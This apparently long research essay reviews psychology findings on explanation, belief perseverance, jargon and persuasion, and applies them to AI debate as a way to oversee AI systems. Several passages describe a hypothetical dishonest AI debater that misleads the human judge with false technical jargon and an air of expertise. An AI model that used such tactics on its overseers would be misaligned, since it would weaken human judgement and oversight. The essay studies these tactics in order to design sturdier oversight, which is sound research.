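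## When explaining, or hearing an explanation, strengthens a belief

In the policy experiments, people usually explained a policy badly but kept their opinion. Explaining why a claim might be true can even make people more confident that it is, so an honest debater who asks the judge how the melting ice cube lowers the water level could strengthen the judge's belief that it does. Psychologists were studying this effect 25 years before Rozenblit and Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth.

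Ross, Lepper, Strack and Steinmetz published an early demonstration of this effect in 1977. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, report that participants in the 1977 study read the case histories of psychiatric patients and then explained why a later event in a patient's life might have happened, such as suicide or a contribution to the Peace Corps. Although the participants knew the event was hypothetical, explaining it made them think it was more likely. Other researchers have since found the same effect for elections, sports results and people's own success at anagrams, and Tešić and Hahn describe the research as consistent on this point.

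### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

People can also hold on to a belief after learning that the evidence for it was fake. *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports experiments in which experimenters told students that they had done well or badly at a new task, such as telling real suicide notes from invented ones. The experimenters then revealed that they had fixed the results in advance. The students understood this, but their opinions of their own ability still followed the fake results.

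Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, tested whether explanations help such beliefs persist. They gave each Stanford student a file on two firefighters, one successful and one unsuccessful, that showed each man's choices between risky and cautious actions. The successful firefighter took risks in half of the files and was cautious in the other half. The students wrote a page explaining the relationship they had found. Two-thirds of them then learned that the experimenters had invented crucial parts of the files, had assigned them a relationship at random, and didn't know the true one.

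All the students then estimated how often good and bad firefighters choose the risky option. Among those who still trusted the files, students who had seen the risk-taker succeed expected good firefighters to choose it 51.8 percentage points more often than bad ones. Students who had seen the cautious man succeed expected good firefighters to choose it 14.2 points less often, which put the two groups 66 points apart. Among students who knew about the deception, the gap was still 37 points, or 57 percent of the original. On two other measures, about 71 percent of the gap remained.

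Everyone in that experiment had written an explanation, so Anderson and colleagues ran a second experiment with 60 students, only some of whom wrote one. The table gives the gap between students who had seen the risk-taker succeed and those who had seen the cautious man succeed. If learning about the deception had undone its effects, the last two columns would be close to zero.

| Measure | Never learned the files were fake (no explanation) | Explained, then learned | Learned without explaining |
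|---|---|---|---|
| Expected risky choices, good minus bad firefighters (percentage points) | 111.4 | 74.3 | 53.5 |
| The same, for five new questions (percentage points) | 80.6 | 67.6 | 36.0 |
| Predictions about four new trainees (each group's score from −4 to 4) | 5.2 | 3.8 | 0.8 |

Students kept part of the belief even without writing an explanation, but those who wrote one kept more of it. Each group had only ten students, and on the first measure alone the effect of explaining could have been chance, though it was clear on the three measures combined. The experiment also had no group that explained the relationship and went on trusting the files, so we can't tell whether explaining made the belief stronger from the start or only made it harder to give up.

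The students seem to have understood the deception. They could describe it accurately, and thought it had little to do with the truth about firefighters. One student who had seen the risk-taker succeed warned that the experiment would fail, "since it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative".

Holding on to a belief like this can be reasonable, because even a fake file could remind someone of a real mechanism, such as the need to enter a burning building quickly. But students who saw opposite files formed opposite beliefs, and they can't all have been right.

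The kind of explanation students wrote may also have mattered. Some gave a general causal account, in which a brave firefighter saves people while a timid one stands by. Others only restated that the better firefighter had made more risky choices. In the first experiment, students who gave a causal account held on to their belief more after learning the truth. The second experiment found a difference in the same direction, but it could have been chance.

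### Assuming a claim in order to explain it

Hirt and Markman describe two accounts of why explaining has this effect. In the older one, people judge how likely something is by how easily supporting arguments come to mind, and someone who has just written an explanation already has such arguments in mind. Anderson and New, in *Argument availability as a mediator of social theory perseverance*, similarly suggest that a belief may depend on which causal arguments are more available to a person.

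Koehler proposed a slightly different account in 1991. To explain a claim, a person temporarily assumes it is true and looks at how well the evidence fits it. The assumption affects which evidence she looks for and how she interprets it. She finds a reasonable fit and becomes more confident, without asking whether the same evidence would fit another answer just as well.

This is a problem for the debate proposal, because "How does the melting cube make the water level go down?" requires the judge to assume the false answer. On Koehler's account, it would be safer to ask her what happens to the water, step by step, as the ice melts. She could still get stuck on how much of the cube sits below the surface, but she wouldn't be working towards a conclusion the debater had chosen.

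### Explaining a second possibility

Hirt and Markman studied whether a second explanation could undo the effect of the first. They used the firefighter task with 307 students, but balanced it so the files favoured no relationship. Some students explained why risk-taking might help firefighters, why it might hurt them, or why it might make no difference. Others explained two of these possibilities in turn. The students then rated the relationship from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive).

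Students who explained nothing gave an average rating of 8.24. Those who explained only why risk-taking might help gave 10.12, and those who explained only why it might hurt gave 5.87. All six groups that explained two possibilities averaged between 8.24 and 8.93, close to the students who explained nothing. Students in these six groups were about as confident in their ratings as everyone else, so they hadn't simply become confused and picked a number near the middle.

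In another experiment, with 548 students and two invented football teams, a second explanation removed the bias even when it favoured the same team as the first. Some students explained both a close win and a convincing win by one team. Their predictions were no longer biased, but their recall was still skewed towards that team, compared with that of students who had explained nothing. Hirt and Markman conclude that a second explanation gets people to imagine further outcomes, which they hadn't done while thinking about only one.

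This worked only when the second possibility was believable. In the last experiment, 115 baseball fans estimated the chance that the Montreal Expos would win their division.

| What the fans explained | Average estimate for the Expos |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| An Expos win | 69% |
| An Expos win, then a Cardinals win | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Cubs win | 51% |
| An Expos win, then a win by a team of their choice | 45% |
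| An Expos win, then a Marlins win | 64% |

The Florida Marlins were a new team that nobody expected to win. Trying to explain how they might win hardly reduced the fans' confidence in the Expos, perhaps because it reminded them how unlikely a Marlins win was. Among fans who explained only an Expos win, those who knew more about baseball also gave lower estimates of the Expos' chances, so knowledge seems to weaken the effect of explaining somewhat.

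An honest debater has to argue for an answer that may seem as unlikely to the judge as the Marlins did to these fans. If the debater asks her to explain why the water level might stay the same, and she can't think of a reason, she may take that as a sign that the answer is wrong. The debater could first give her a hint, such as that a floating object pushes aside its own weight in water.

Even when the second explanation worked, it only brought people back to about where they would have been without explaining anything. A judge who began 85 percent confident in the false answer, rose to 92 while explaining it and then considered the true answer might only return to 85. The students who explained only one relationship moved towards the one they had explained. This suggests that the debater should ask the judge to explain only the true answer, at least if it seems possible to her.

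Hirt and Markman also cite research, including Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in which considering the opposite reduced ordinary overconfidence. Koriat and colleagues report that in earlier studies, people were wrong about 20 percent of the time when they called an answer absolutely certain, even though they were willing to bet money on those answers.

### When an explanation satisfies the person who gives it

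These results are compatible with the research on the illusion of explanatory depth, because rated understanding is different from confidence in an answer. A judge could notice that she understands floating objects less well than she thought, but still become surer of her answer that the level drops, because she has spent five minutes picturing it.

The debate proposal, however, works only if both fall. One hypothesis is that this depends on whether the judge can give an explanation that satisfies her. Succeeding would give her a reason to believe her answer, and failing would give her a reason to doubt it. This would fit the contrast between firefighters and zippers. Almost anyone can invent a story about a brave firefighter without getting stuck, whereas someone explaining a zipper has to say how particular parts lock and unlock.

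Some details of the experiments also fit this hypothesis. In Anderson and colleagues' first firefighter experiment, the students with a causal account held on to their beliefs more. In Wilson and Marsh's study of household devices, students who wrote more causal links lowered their ratings of understanding less. But none of these experiments measured both belief and rated understanding in the same people, so the hypothesis fits the results but is still an untested guess.

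In 2013, Fernbach, Sloman, St. Louis and Shube studied how consumers respond to explanations of new products. According to their abstract, quoted in the forum post *[LINK] Breaking the illusion of understanding*, trying to explain how a product works made people willing to pay less for it if they had scored low on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and more if they had scored high. The researchers think that explaining exposed the low scorers' illusion of understanding, and they report that the test also predicts how prone people are to that illusion.

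The same task therefore made a product less attractive to some people and more attractive to others, as the hypothesis would predict if the high scorers gave explanations that satisfied them. The increase may have been small, since according to the forum post's summary the high scorers hardly changed. The amount someone will pay for a product is also weak evidence of what she believes, because she may enjoy owning something she understands or dislike something that has just made her feel stupid.

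It may also matter whether the debater asks how something works or why a claim is true, but the evidence for this comes mainly from the policy experiments, where the difference has not replicated well. The firefighter experiments suggest that asking for causes offers little protection when causes are easy to invent.

The judge can invent a story about the escaping air about as easily as one about a brave firefighter. If the hypothesis is right, a judge who writes that story down and is pleased with it will become more confident in the false answer. The debater would need to ask about the depth of the floating cube before the judge settles on her story.

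### Explanations from other people

A debate judge also hears explanations she didn't produce herself. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022), in *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, tested how well a false explanation can satisfy people. They studied 149 trainee primary-school teachers in Germany, most of whom had taken no physics in their last three years at school. Each watched one of two videos about force. Both videos were a little over two minutes long and had the same narrator, drawings and examples.

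One video was correct. The other was based on a common misconception, that a moving object stores force and stops when the force runs out. For example, a golf ball stopped rolling because of friction in the correct video and because it had used up its force in the other. Before and after watching, the students took a test that included both scientifically correct options and options that someone with the misconception would choose.

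| | Correct video | False video |
|---|---|---|
| Correct options chosen, before and after | 45% → 63% | 48% → 50% |
| Misconception options chosen, before and after | 33% → 35% | 34% → 65% |
| Belief of understanding (1 is strongest, 5 weakest) | 1.71 | 1.66 |

The false video gave students as strong a feeling of understanding as the correct one did, so they couldn't have used that feeling to tell which kind of video they had watched. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer had expected the feeling to be stronger with the false video, because it fits everyday experience. The students who saw the false video chose about as many correct options as before. They seem to have added the misconception to what they knew without noticing that the two conflict.

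The measure of understanding was a composite that included whether the video was scientifically correct and used good examples. The students also had reason to trust a video that a researcher showed them, whereas a debate judge knows that one side is probably wrong. But a capable AI debater could be much more persuasive than a two-minute video with stick figures.

People can also be satisfied by an explanation that explains little. Cruz and Lombrozo, in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, ran nine experiments with 6,698 people. In one, participants read why scented candles supposedly cause bladder cancer. The explanation was that burning them changes how bladder cells replicate, which leads to cancer. This is circular, since it adds little to the claim that the candles cause cancer. Some participants read a version that added "specifically, changing base excision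 repair".

Adding jargon like this made circular explanations more satisfying, by 0.68 points on a 7-point scale, though people didn't find them any easier to comprehend. Replacing ordinary words with jargon made them more satisfying (by 0.40 points) but less comprehensible (by 0.48). When explanations spelled out every step, jargon made them harder to comprehend and sometimes less satisfying.

Cruz and Lombrozo think people notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the technical term fills it. People rated circular explanations with jargon as having fewer gaps than those without it. They did so even when the researchers invented the terms, for example by turning "hydrolysis" into "dryholysis", so they can't have been relying on what the words meant.

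Mechanistic language may have a similar effect on judgements of logic. Schoenherr and Thomson (2021), in *Persuasive Features of Scientific Explanations*, asked people to judge whether short arguments were logically valid. When the arguments used words like "force" and "cause", people were more overconfident about invalid arguments than valid ones, after allowing for accuracy. When the arguments were about what something wants or believes, people were more overconfident about the valid ones.

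### A false account in the gap

Cruz and Lombrozo also tested two ways of reducing the appeal of jargon, and both helped. In one experiment, people answered a follow-up question that required information missing from the circular explanation. In another, 512 people wrote their own explanation of the phenomenon. According to the published estimates, explanations with jargon were about 1.1 points more satisfying than plain ones before people wrote their own, and about 0.5 points afterwards.

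The same people also predicted how good someone else would find their own explanation. Reading jargon had raised these predictions by about 0.8 points before they wrote anything, but by only 0.2 points afterwards. So people largely stopped thinking that the jargon had equipped them to explain the matter, yet they still preferred the explanation that contained it. A debate judge could similarly learn that she doesn't understand the melting cube and go on favouring the debater who sounds as if it does. (Everyone in this experiment wrote explanations, so some of the change may have come from forgetting which version had the jargon. And satisfaction with an explanation isn't the same as believing it.)

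Suppose the honest debater's request works, and the judge can't explain how the escaping air lowers the water. The dishonest debater can now tell her that the air pocket adds to the cube's hydrostatic displacement, which collapses when the pocket opens. This is false and only restates her idea that the bubble took up room, but it supplies a technical term where she got stuck. She might have known before the request that her answer was a hunch, but now she has what looks like an expert's reason for it.

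None of these experiments tested that sequence. The trainee teachers saw the false video without first failing to explain force, and Cruz and Lombrozo's participants read the jargon before they tried to explain anything. A judge who has just found a gap in her own account might examine the next one more carefully. But the risk is serious enough that the honest debater shouldn't expose a gap without filling it. It should have the true mechanism ready in plain words, with every step included, and it should question the dishonest debater's account as closely as it questioned the judge's. In this case it could ask how much water the cube displaces while the air is still inside, and how much water the melted ice adds.

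## Whether doubt makes people more open to experts and arguments

After an honest debater exposes a gap in the judge's account of the melting ice cube, it still has to persuade her that the water level stays the same. Having just noticed her own ignorance, she may listen more carefully to a debater that knows better. But she may also hold on to her view more stubbornly, or decide that she can't tell a good argument from a bad one. Psychologists have tested this by having people explain something and then showing them someone else's view. Explaining seemed to make people more receptive to the views of economists, but it made them less receptive to persuasive arguments.

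### Economists and the general public

Johnston and Ballard (2016) found that telling Americans that economists held a view on an economic question moved them no further towards it than telling them that the general public held it. Meyers, Turpin and colleagues (2020), in *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert (economist) opinion*, suspected that the illusion of explanatory depth was partly responsible. Someone who thinks she already understands how trade with China affects the US economy may feel that economists have little to teach her. If she tries to explain it and fails, she should realise that economists know things that she and the public don't.

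In their experiments, people rated their agreement with a statement such as "Trade with China makes most Americans better off" from 1 to 5, where 3 meant uncertain. They then saw how 100 people had supposedly answered, and rated the statement again. For trade with China, 41 of the 100 agreed and 59 strongly agreed. Some participants read that the 100 were professional economists, and others read that they were members of the public. Both groups saw the same numbers, so any difference in how much people changed their ratings had to come from who they thought had answered.

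In the first study, nobody explained anything. In the next three, everyone wrote something before seeing the 100 answers. In the fifth, a comparison group copied out a passage instead. The table shows how far people moved towards the answers they saw.

| Study | What people wrote beforehand | Shift towards economists | Shift towards the public | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing (trade with China) | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
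| 1 | Nothing (gold standard) | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 2 | How trade with China affects the economy | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 3 | How trade with China affects the economy | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| 3 | How a city recycles its waste | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| 4 | How their economic issue works | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 4 | Why they hold their view of it | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 4 | How a helicopter takes flight | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
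| 5 | How their economic issue works | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 5 | A copied passage | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

In Studies 2 to 4, people moved clearly further towards economists' views than towards the public's. It made little difference whether they had explained the economic issue, recycling or helicopters. The researchers concluded that a failed explanation gives people a general feeling of ignorance, which makes them rely more on experts. This would fit the later finding by Meyers and colleagues that people who explain a zipper also lower their ratings of how well they understand other things.

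People who wrote about their reasons in Study 4 also favoured the economists. Meyers and colleagues intended this group as a comparison, but its members seem to have done much the same task as the people who explained mechanisms. One of two coders judged that 48 percent of the mechanism group and 43 percent of the reasons group had tried to explain how the issue works. The researchers point out that it is hard to say why you believe a ship floats without describing what keeps it up.

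### The missing difference

Study 5 was the only one that randomly assigned people either to explain something or to copy text, a task that shouldn't expose any ignorance. People favoured the economists by 0.17 points after explaining and by 0.12 after copying. The gap of 0.05 could easily be chance, and Meyers and colleagues say that the study failed to replicate their effect. The explanation group also ended up smaller, with 246 people compared with 403 in the copying group, probably because many people quit rather than write an explanation. If the groups started out equal, about two in five people in the explanation group must have left.

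The researchers pooled the data from all five studies to get a stronger test. People who had explained something or given reasons moved 0.30 points towards economists and 0.12 towards the public, while those who had done neither moved 0.20 towards economists and 0.21 towards the public. The difference between these two patterns was statistically significant and is the basis for the paper's main conclusion.

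But the pooled figures for people who hadn't explained anything don't match the individual studies. In those studies, they moved towards the public by 0.11, 0.13 and 0.16 points, so the pooled figure of 0.21 can't be an average of these results. Averaging the published results, weighted by group size, gives shifts of about 0.26 points towards economists and 0.14 towards the public. On these figures, people who hadn't explained anything favoured economists by about 0.12 points, and explaining added about 0.06 points, compared with 0.19 on the pooled figures.

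The article also reports 2,862 unique participants in the pooled data, but the five studies recruited only 2,657. An earlier version of the work, Meyers's (2019) master's thesis, *Inducing Feelings of Ignorance Makes People More Receptive to Expert (economist) Opinion*, gives 2,650. The extra 205 or so are probably the 204 people in Study 1, who each rated two statements and may have been counted twice in the pooled data.

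In a footnote, Meyers and colleagues report that when they left out Study 1 and used only Studies 4 and 5, they found no clear difference in the preference for economists between people who had written something of their own and people who had copied text (p = 0.52). The published statistics imply that writing increased the preference by about 0.06 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.3. This estimate is too imprecise to support the claim in Meyers's thesis that the preference in these two studies was more than twice as strong after people had an illusion of knowledge exposed.

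So people may favour economists somewhat whether or not they have explained anything. Study 1 had only 204 participants, so a small preference could easily have gone undetected. On the gold standard, they favoured economists by 0.18 points, slightly more than the people who explained economic issues or helicopters in Study 4. That difference wasn't statistically significant either, but it gives little support to the idea that people ignore expertise until something makes them feel ignorant.

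Participants also rated their understanding before and after explaining, but Meyers and colleagues don't report how much those ratings fell, or whether the people whose ratings fell most moved furthest towards the economists. Those results would help to test their theory. Participants' positions became slightly less extreme in Studies 3 and 4, whatever they wrote about, and no less extreme in Study 5. This is roughly what one would expect given the failed replications in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*.

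### An argument instead of an authority

Participants in these experiments saw only how many economists agreed, not their arguments, whereas a debate judge hears each side make a case. Humiston (2023), in *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion*, came closer to a debate by testing whether people are more open to an argument about a policy after trying to explain the policy. David Rand, who studies misinformation and persuasion, supervised the work, a master's thesis at MIT's Sloan School of Management.

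Humiston first confirmed, with a much larger sample than in earlier studies, that people rate their understanding of a policy lower after explaining it. The next experiment crossed a request for an explanation with a persuasive argument. In this design, some people explain and then read the argument, some do only one, and some do neither. The experimenter can see how much the argument changes people's positions and whether it changes them more after an explanation.

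Humiston predicted that explaining a policy would make people more open to an argument about it, but people who had explained the policy beforehand changed their positions less than people who hadn't. The Decision Lab, in *Why do we think we understand the world more than we actually do?*, adds that the comparison group did a neutral task, such as describing their morning routine, and that the argument opposed people's own views. But it describes everyone as reading the argument, which doesn't fit a crossed design, so those details may not be reliable.

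It's hard to know how much weight to give this result, because the thesis abstract reports its direction but not its size, and a single experiment can mislead, as the early findings on policy explanations showed. But the result contradicted Humiston's prediction, so it is less likely that hopes for a particular answer influenced the analysis.

If the result holds for factual questions, an explanation request could harm the honest debater even if it first lowers the judge's confidence as intended. Suppose the judge is 85 percent confident that the water level goes down, and the honest debater's argument would normally bring her down to 50. An explanation request might first lower her to 75 but also halve the effect of the argument, so that she ends up at about 58. She would still favour the false answer despite having admitted her ignorance. The dishonest debater's arguments would also have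 less effect on her, but it needs them less because she already favours its answer.

### Why the two results might differ

The evidence that explaining makes people more receptive to economists is so weak that there may be no conflict to resolve. Explaining could leave how people treat experts unchanged and make them treat arguments worse, or it could have no real effect on either.

If both results are right, the difference between authority and argument could explain them. A woman can follow the economists simply because she believes they know more than she does, but to accept an argument about trade, she has to judge whether its premises are true and whether the conclusion follows. After a failed explanation, she may trust her own judgement less, and so rely more on the economists and give less weight to an argument she no longer feels able to assess. This can be sensible, because someone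 who knows little about a subject can find a false argument as convincing as a true one.

Neither team tested this account. An experiment could do so by having people either explain something or copy text, then giving everyone the same argument, attributed to an expert for some of them and unattributed for the others. If explaining makes people trust their own judgement less, it should make the argument less persuasive when it is unattributed but not when it comes from an expert. The experiment should also include weak arguments, to test whether explaining makes people worse at telling them from strong ones or only harder to persuade.

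Explaining a policy could also make people defensive. Someone who has just written two vague sentences about a policy he supports may feel foolish and take the argument against it as a further attack. The Decision Lab similarly suggests that people may become more committed to their views when they realise how little they understand. Study 5 by Meyers and colleagues offers some evidence that this isn't a general reaction. If explaining had made people defensive, they should have moved less towards both groups, but their shifts of 0.32 and 0.15 were close to the copying group's 0.28 and 0.16. Most of them probably had little to defend, though, since their average rating of the statements was only a little above "uncertain". People who care about a policy may react differently.

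Explaining the policies may also have strengthened people's beliefs, as writing about firefighters did, making an argument against the policy less persuasive. If so, the people who wrote the most satisfying explanations should resist the argument most. If defensiveness is the cause, the most resistance should come from those who wrote the worst ones. Grading the explanations would help distinguish these possibilities, though people who write better explanations may also differ in other ways.

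The subject matter differed too. Whether trade with China makes most Americans better off is largely a factual question, although Meyers and colleagues describe their participants' ratings as normative beliefs. Support for a policy also depends on what people value, so the ice cube question is more like the economists' questions than the policy questions. But the judge in the ice cube debate hears arguments, as Humiston's participants did, and we can't infer how she will respond to them from a result about opinion counts.

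Relying on authority wouldn't help the judge much anyway. Economists know more about trade than the public does, so people who move towards economists' views will usually be more accurate. In a debate, both AI systems may know more physics than the judge, and the dishonest one has an incentive to sound like an expert. If feeling ignorant makes her defer to whichever side seems more knowledgeable, she may choose the wrong side with more confidence than before.

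A judge who finds out that she doesn't understand how the AI systems work might not become more cautious. The Decision Lab describes a study at Erasmus University in Rotterdam in which students tried to explain how ChatGPT works. Afterwards they rated their understanding lower, but were no less likely to say they would use it in future.

### Telling true claims from false ones

Doubt helps the judge only if it weakens her belief in false claims more than her belief in true ones. Shane Littrell, Ethan Meyers and Jonathan Fugelsang tested whether explaining one's judgements has this effect. Kara-Yakoubian (2024), in *Explanatory reflection reduces pseudo-profound bullshit receptivity, study finds*, describes their three studies. In the first, 136 people rated how profound ten statements were. Five were popular motivational quotes, and five were pseudo-profound, meaning they sounded deep but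 had no real content. The participants then explained in writing why they had found each statement profound or not, and rated it again.

The second study repeated this with 143 people and added a separate experiment in which 138 people rated the truth of real scientific statements and of nonsense that sounded scientific. The third study used real and fake news headlines, with 130 people in one experiment and 112 in another. About half of the participants saw the statements without a source, and the rest saw them attributed to famous leaders, famous scientists or mainstream news outlets, depending on the type of statement.

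Explaining their ratings made people less receptive to the pseudo-profound statements but had no clear effect on their belief in the scientific nonsense or the fake headlines. Littrell thinks that reflection helps when people already know something about the topic or when the wording of a claim shows that it is faulty. With technical claims or current events, people may not know enough to find the fault and may rely instead on how expert the source seems. Even after reflecting, people sometimes found scientific nonsense and fake news from an authoritative source almost as convincing as true statements from an anonymous one.

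A false answer in an AI debate will usually be more like the scientific nonsense than the pseudo-profound statements. "The water level goes down" is a clear claim, and nothing in its wording suggests it's false. The judge can reject it only if she knows, or can work out, how much water a floating object displaces.

This comparison has limits, because the task was closer to asking for reasons than to asking for an explanation. Participants said what a statement meant and why they had rated it as they did. Littrell suggests that asking them why a claim might be wrong, or what evidence supports it, might have worked better. People also rated the statements twice, so ratings of the pseudo-profound ones may have fallen partly because the question was repeated. But ratings of the fake headlines didn't clearly fall, so if repetition affects all ratings alike, it can't be the whole explanation.

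Cruz and Lombrozo test more directly whether people doubt bad explanations in particular. In the experiment where people answered a follow-up question, about half of the 1,026 participants read circular explanations, while the others read complete ones that described each step between cause and effect. Only the complete explanations contained the answer, so ideally the question would have lowered people's opinion of the circular explanations without changing their opinion of the complete ones.

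Cruz and Lombrozo found that the question reduced the appeal of jargon in circular explanations, but they found no clear reduction in complete ones. Their published estimates show that satisfaction with explanations that contained jargon fell by about 0.2 points on a 7-point scale, whether they were circular or complete. People also saw more gaps in both, by about 0.4 points. Plain circular explanations became about 0.2 points more satisfying after the question, although they were just as empty, and plain complete ones hardly changed.

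The question therefore seems to have made people warier of technical language in general, not better at spotting circular reasoning. Some people who read a complete but jargon-filled explanation may have failed to find the answer in it and blamed the explanation. An honest debater could face the same problem if it asked the judge a hard question and then gave her a correct but technical account of displacement. She might doubt that account about as much as she doubts the dishonest debater's jargon.

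## The case for asking a judge to explain, premise by premise

An honest debater that asks the judge to explain the false answer is relying on an argument with five premises:

1. The judge overrates her grasp of why the false answer is right.
2. Asking her to explain it lowers her rating of that grasp.
3. With a lower rating, she becomes less confident in the answer.
4. Her confidence falls more for false answers than it would for true ones.
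5. She then gives more weight to the honest debater's evidence.

The argument depends on all five premises, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. If each premise had a 70 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, all five would hold only about 17 percent of the time. But asking a judge to explain can still work when the argument fails, because the right question can make her doubt a false answer without exposing any illusion about her understanding.

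### A false answer with no gap in it

Suppose the judge believes that summer comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun. When asked to explain how this works, she writes that the Earth's orbit is an ellipse, so its distance from the Sun changes during the year. She adds that things get warmer when they are closer to a source of heat, so the Earth is warmest when it is nearest the Sun, and that is summer. She never got stuck, so if she rated her understanding as a 6 beforehand, she has no reason to change her rating.

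Much of what she wrote is true. NOAA's *Why does Earth have Seasons?*, a page for schools from the US weather and oceans agency, says that the idea "makes sense" and that the orbit is slightly elongated. MsMentorAdmin, an adviser to science teachers, adds that many textbooks exaggerate the ellipse and that students know they feel warmer closer to a heater. The judge's only mistake is assuming that the change in distance causes the seasons. In fact, as Science-Education-Research's *summer occurs when the Earth is nearest the Sun* points out, the Earth is nearest the Sun in early January and farthest from it in July.

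Learning Subwiki's *Illusion of explanatory depth* distinguishes shallow understanding from misconception. People can usually detect shallow understanding by reflecting on it, but a misconception seems consistent, and more reflection usually won't reveal the mistake. The wiki offers no data for this, though the bicycle drawings with a chain around both wheels are a good example of such a misconception.

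The proposal works only if the judge can discover, by trying to explain, that she overrates her understanding. A judge whose account is complete but false will not discover it that way. She still overrates her understanding in a broader sense, because her account is wrong. The 2025 definition of an illusion of understanding in *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* includes people who feel they have understood an explanation that seems correct but isn't.

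### Asking about Australia

The debater can do better by asking why the northern and southern hemispheres have opposite seasons. If distance from the Sun caused the seasons, the whole planet would have summer at once. The University of Rochester's *The Seasons* uses the same fact to show why the distance account is wrong. The judge now has to deal with a contradiction rather than a gap, because her account has all its steps but predicts something she knows to be false.

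*Some Assembly Required* (Sherin, Krakowski and Lee, 2012) describes interviews with American students in or just after seventh and eighth grade. The interviewers asked the students to explain why it is warmer in summer and to draw a picture, then raised difficulties for their accounts. One student, called Angela in the paper, said at once that the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer. When the interviewer mentioned that it is winter in Australia during the American summer, she laughed nervously and asked for a new sheet of paper. She had planned a trip to Australia and knew about its seasons. She gave up her explanation but couldn't find another one.

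Jill gave the same explanation and hadn't heard about Australia's seasons. She kept her explanation and suggested that Australia gets "weird seasons" because of where it is. William had heard that other places have summer when Chicago has winter, and gave China as an example. He apparently didn't notice that this conflicted with what he had just said about the Earth's distance from the Sun.

The interviewers' wording may have mattered. They asked Angela whether her picture could explain the seasons in Australia or whether those seasons were a problem for it. They asked William only where it might be summer when it is winter in Chicago, which he could answer without thinking about the Sun. A debater should therefore first establish that the judge accepts the fact about Australia's seasons, then ask how *her account* explains winter there.

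Sherin and colleagues had 54 interviews but deliberately made no claims about how often each reaction occurred, so we can't say whether Angela was typical. An adult judge is more likely than Jill to know about Australian winters. But if the question works on the judge, the illusion of explanatory depth explains little of its effect. The debater has presented evidence against her view in the form of a question, as any good cross-examiner would.

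### A false answer that runs out of steps

The belief that reading in dim light damages the eyes looks more promising for the original proposal. The judge can begin by saying that the eyes have to work harder in dim light. This is correct according to The Star's *QuickCheck* (2026), a newspaper fact check that found no scientific evidence of permanent damage. She then has to explain how tired eyes tonight lead to worse eyesight in ten years. If she says that the strain adds up, the debater can ask what in the eye fails to recover by morning. She can't simply assume that the eyes don't recover, because legs that ache after a long walk do. Most people would be unable to explain any further.

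Asking a judge for a mechanism exposes an illusion only if she first rated her understanding highly. The Star notes that people tend to hear this warning from a parent, a grandparent or a concerned aunt. A judge who believes the warning because her mother told her might rate her understanding as a 2 and still be 90 percent sure it is true. Asking her for a mechanism would then only confirm the poor understanding she had already admitted.

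She also can't tell from her failure whether a mechanism exists. SUNY College of Optometry's *Myopia Study Proposes a New Explanation* (2026) describes a hypothesis that prolonged close-up focus in low light could drive nearsightedness by limiting how much light reaches the retina. This cause hasn't been established, and nearsightedness is only one thing people might mean by damage, but the proposed mechanism is the sort of step the judge couldn't supply.

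The usual verdict may still be right. The Star says that an article in the *British Medical Journal* debunked the belief in 2007. However, *Medical myths* (Vreeman and Carroll, 2007) introduces its list as a "light hearted reminder" that doctors can be wrong, which doesn't sound conclusive. A judge who drops the belief because she can't finish her explanation may reach the right verdict for a poor reason. If the dishonest debater knows about the retina hypothesis, it can offer her the missing step, and her doubt will soon disappear.

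### Whether the request lowers her rating

The claim with the most evidence is that asking people to explain something lowers their ratings of how well they understand it. The objection is that the average drops are small, and partly due to rating twice or to the general effect. A single judge's rating may not change, or may even rise.

The interviews about the seasons suggest one way it could rise. A student called Leslie began her answer with daylight saving time, then said that longer days make summer warmer, and then talked about India and the equator. Sherin and colleagues think she was working out her explanation as she spoke. A judge like Leslie has no settled explanation to test when she is asked for one, and she may build one she likes while answering.

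A request can also lead the judge from one false account to another. Kelly first said that the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer and drew its orbit. When the interviewer asked her to mark where "we" are in summer and in winter, she put the winter mark on the side of the Earth facing away from the Sun. She then said that the side facing the Sun has summer while the other side has winter. This account fits Australia's opposite seasons fairly well, so the question that troubled Angela would no longer trouble Kelly. But the Earth turns once a day, so under this account the seasons would have to change just as fast. The debater would have to notice the switch and ask about the Earth's rotation instead.

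The reply is that the debater doesn't need the judge's rating to fall. It can read her explanation, see where she got stuck or what she assumed, and direct its argument there. This is a good reason to ask for an explanation, but it treats the request as a way for the debater to learn about the judge. The proposal was that the judge would learn something about herself.

### From a lower rating to lower confidence

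If the judge lowers her rating of how well she understands the mechanism, her confidence in the premise should fall only to the extent that it came from that understanding, as with aspirin. She has lost most of her reason to believe that dim light damages the eyes if she believed it because she could picture how it happens, but not if she relied on her mother or an optician.

To learn what the judge's belief rests on, the debater could ask why she believes the answer before asking how it works. This may strengthen her belief, because people sometimes hold a view more firmly after thinking about why they hold it. But if she answers "my optician told me", the debater knows not to attack a mechanism she never relied on, and would do better to discuss what opticians know.

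The main objection is empirical. In the larger policy experiments, people lowered their ratings of their own understanding but kept their opinions, and in the firefighter experiments, explaining a claim made people believe it more. The best reply is that policy opinions include values and firefighter stories are easy to invent, so neither result shows what happens when someone fails to explain a factual claim. That reply leaves the premise open but provides no evidence for it.

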